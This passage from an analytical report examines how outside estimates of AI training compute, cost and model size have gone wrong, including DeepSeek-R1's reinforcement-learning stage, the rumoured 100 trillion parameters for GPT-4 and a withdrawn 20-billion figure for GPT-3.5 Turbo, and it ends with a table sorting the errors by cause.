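| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

At peak 16-bit speed, these chips could have performed 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, so Epoch AI's estimate would have required more than 100% utilization. At the 2–20% utilization suggested earlier for reinforcement learning, the work took between 1.0 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which makes the estimate between 6 and 60 times too high. The estimate would be even further off if one counted only the training that led to R1's own parameters, since R1-Zero was a separate model.

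The error was probably in the upper part of that range. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, according to its paper. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, R1-Zero wrote about 43 billion tokens, and generating and learning from them took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is 3.5% of what its chips could have done at peak speed. If utilization was the same for all 147,000 hours, the January estimate was about 36 times too high.

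Epoch AI had to guess much of the reinforcement learning set-up and multiply the guesses together, so assuming twice as many answers, each twice as long, would quadruple the compute estimate. The error was smaller in chip-hours. A fifth of V3's 2.8 million hours is 560,000, which is 3.8 times the true number.

The error made little difference to the estimate of R1's total compute. The 6ND rule puts V3's pre-training at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so adding 20% for reinforcement learning instead of 1% raises the total by less than a fifth. The same error would matter far more for a model like Beam.

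#### The second misreading

The $294,000 that headlines gave as the cost of training R1 covers only the work done after V3, which had cost $5.6 million. Together they come to $5.9 million, about 20 times the headline figure.

An outsider who converted $294,000 into compute at $2 an hour and 40% utilization would get 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 16 times too low for the whole model. It is also at least twice too high for the reinforcement learning alone, because such training achieves far less than 40% utilization.

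The reverse had happened in January, when many people took V3's $5.6 million as the cost of R1. That sum was close to the combined cost of the two models, so the later figure misled people more, even though it came from a more detailed disclosure.

### False rumours about model size

#### 100 trillion parameters for GPT-4

In 2021, Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. The number spread widely before GPT-4's release in March 2023, often in a picture with a small circle for GPT-3 and an enormous one for GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed it in an interview that January.

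Altman's denial shows that the rumour was false but not by how much, because OpenAI has never published the model's size. The rumoured figure was 56 times the leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters and about 360 times the leaked figure of 280 billion active parameters.

An estimator who applied the 6ND rule to 100 trillion parameters and GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens would have got 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Guessing the token count from the old ratio of 20 per parameter would have given 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 57,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The second result is much further off because this method squares any error in the parameter count.

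Checking how much hardware the figure implied would have been enough to reject the rumour. Even 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have required about 2 million A100s running for a year at 40% utilization, far more than any AI developer had. Feldman was also describing a plan for a model that was well over a year away, so even an accurate account of OpenAI's thinking in 2021 could have been out of date by 2023.

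#### 20 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 Turbo

In October 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper on CodeFusion, a system for writing code. One of its tables listed GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20 billion parameters. Because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran its models, many readers took this for an accidental leak.

The researchers withdrew the paper, explaining that they had taken the number from a *Forbes* article without citing it and had no direct knowledge of the model's size. On the scale suggested earlier for leaks, the figure's uncertainty rose from a factor of 3, for something like a company statement, to a factor of 31, for a number with no traceable source.

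The withdrawal doesn't prove the 20 billion figure wrong, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. If Li's estimate of about 250 billion is right, 20 billion is too low by a factor of about 12, but Li's figure is also an outside estimate.

#### How a guess hardens into a fact

A figure can also seem more certain as people repeat it, even without new evidence. In 2021, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* listed GPT-3 as trained on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days. Its appendix explains that the chip count was only what an Nvidia press release suggested. The paper calculated the days from OpenAI's published total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and a measured speed of 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip. It noted that 1,000 chips for 20 weeks would have served its purpose equally well.

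A year later, Patterson and colleagues stated the 10,000 chips as fact. The total of 405 chip-years is sound because it follows from OpenAI's figures. But anyone who multiplied the chips, the days and the measured speed would only get back OpenAI's published FLOP, and might mistake the match for confirmation.

### Closed models and missing corrections

No court case, company filing or executive's remark from 2025 or 2026 appears to have revealed the full training compute of a closed frontier model. Musk gave a parameter count for Grok 3 and Grok 4, OpenAI gave a rough number of chips for GPT-6 Astra, and two Chinese companies published their spending. These disclosures narrow some inputs, but none is enough to check an outsider's FLOP estimate.

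Measurable errors therefore come mostly from open models, or from cases where a developer chose to correct an estimate. Developers have more reason to do that when the estimate makes them look bad. Google, for example, had an obvious interest in showing that its emissions were lower than people thought. An estimate that makes a company look good, or that it doesn't mind, may stay wrong for years.

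Epoch AI's list of large models has no record of corrections, so readers can't tell how often its estimates have changed or by how much. Some entries also become outdated. The list still describes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in April 2025, as in training, and calls its estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP preliminary. Outsiders have found errors in Epoch AI's wider database, including the two wrong entries that distorted an early version of the forum post on algorithmic progress. A public log with the old value, the new value and the reason for each change would let researchers measure how accurate the estimates have been.

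Epoch AI reasons that GPT-4.1 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. This argument deserves particular caution, since similar reasoning led people to expect far too much compute for GPT-5. The conclusion about GPT-4.1 is probably safe, but only because 10²⁵ FLOP is a low threshold.

### Failures by cause

The table includes two cases from earlier sections. In the last two rows, the size of the error is either unknown or based on another outside estimate.

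| Cause | Case | Error | Evidence | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed utilization | Model H | 10 times too high | Model card, already public | Count the operations |
| Assumed full-size training | Architecture search | 19 times too high in chip time, 88 in emissions | Google's account of its own search | Compare the P100 and TPU hours |
| Search taken for a single run | Press reports on the same search | About 3,300 times too high | The 2019 paper itself | Look up the row for one run |
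| Guessed reinforcement learning set-up | DeepSeek-R1 | 6 to 60 times too high for that stage | DeepSeek's later disclosure | None at the time; only a wider range |
| Cost without the base model | R1's $294,000 | 16 times too low for the whole model | DeepSeek's report on V3 | Ask which stages the sum covers |
| Rumour about a planned model | GPT-4's 100 trillion parameters | About 56 times too high | Altman's denial; a leak for the size | Work out the chips needed |
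| Efficiency mistaken for compute | DeepSeek-V2, from benchmark scores | 4.6 times too high | Published parameters and tokens | Count the operations |
| Number without a source | GPT-3.5 Turbo's 20 billion parameters | Unknown | Withdrawn paper | Trace the number to its origin |
| Old trend continued | Expectations for GPT-5 | At least 10 times too high, if Epoch AI is right | Outside estimate only | Count the chips available |
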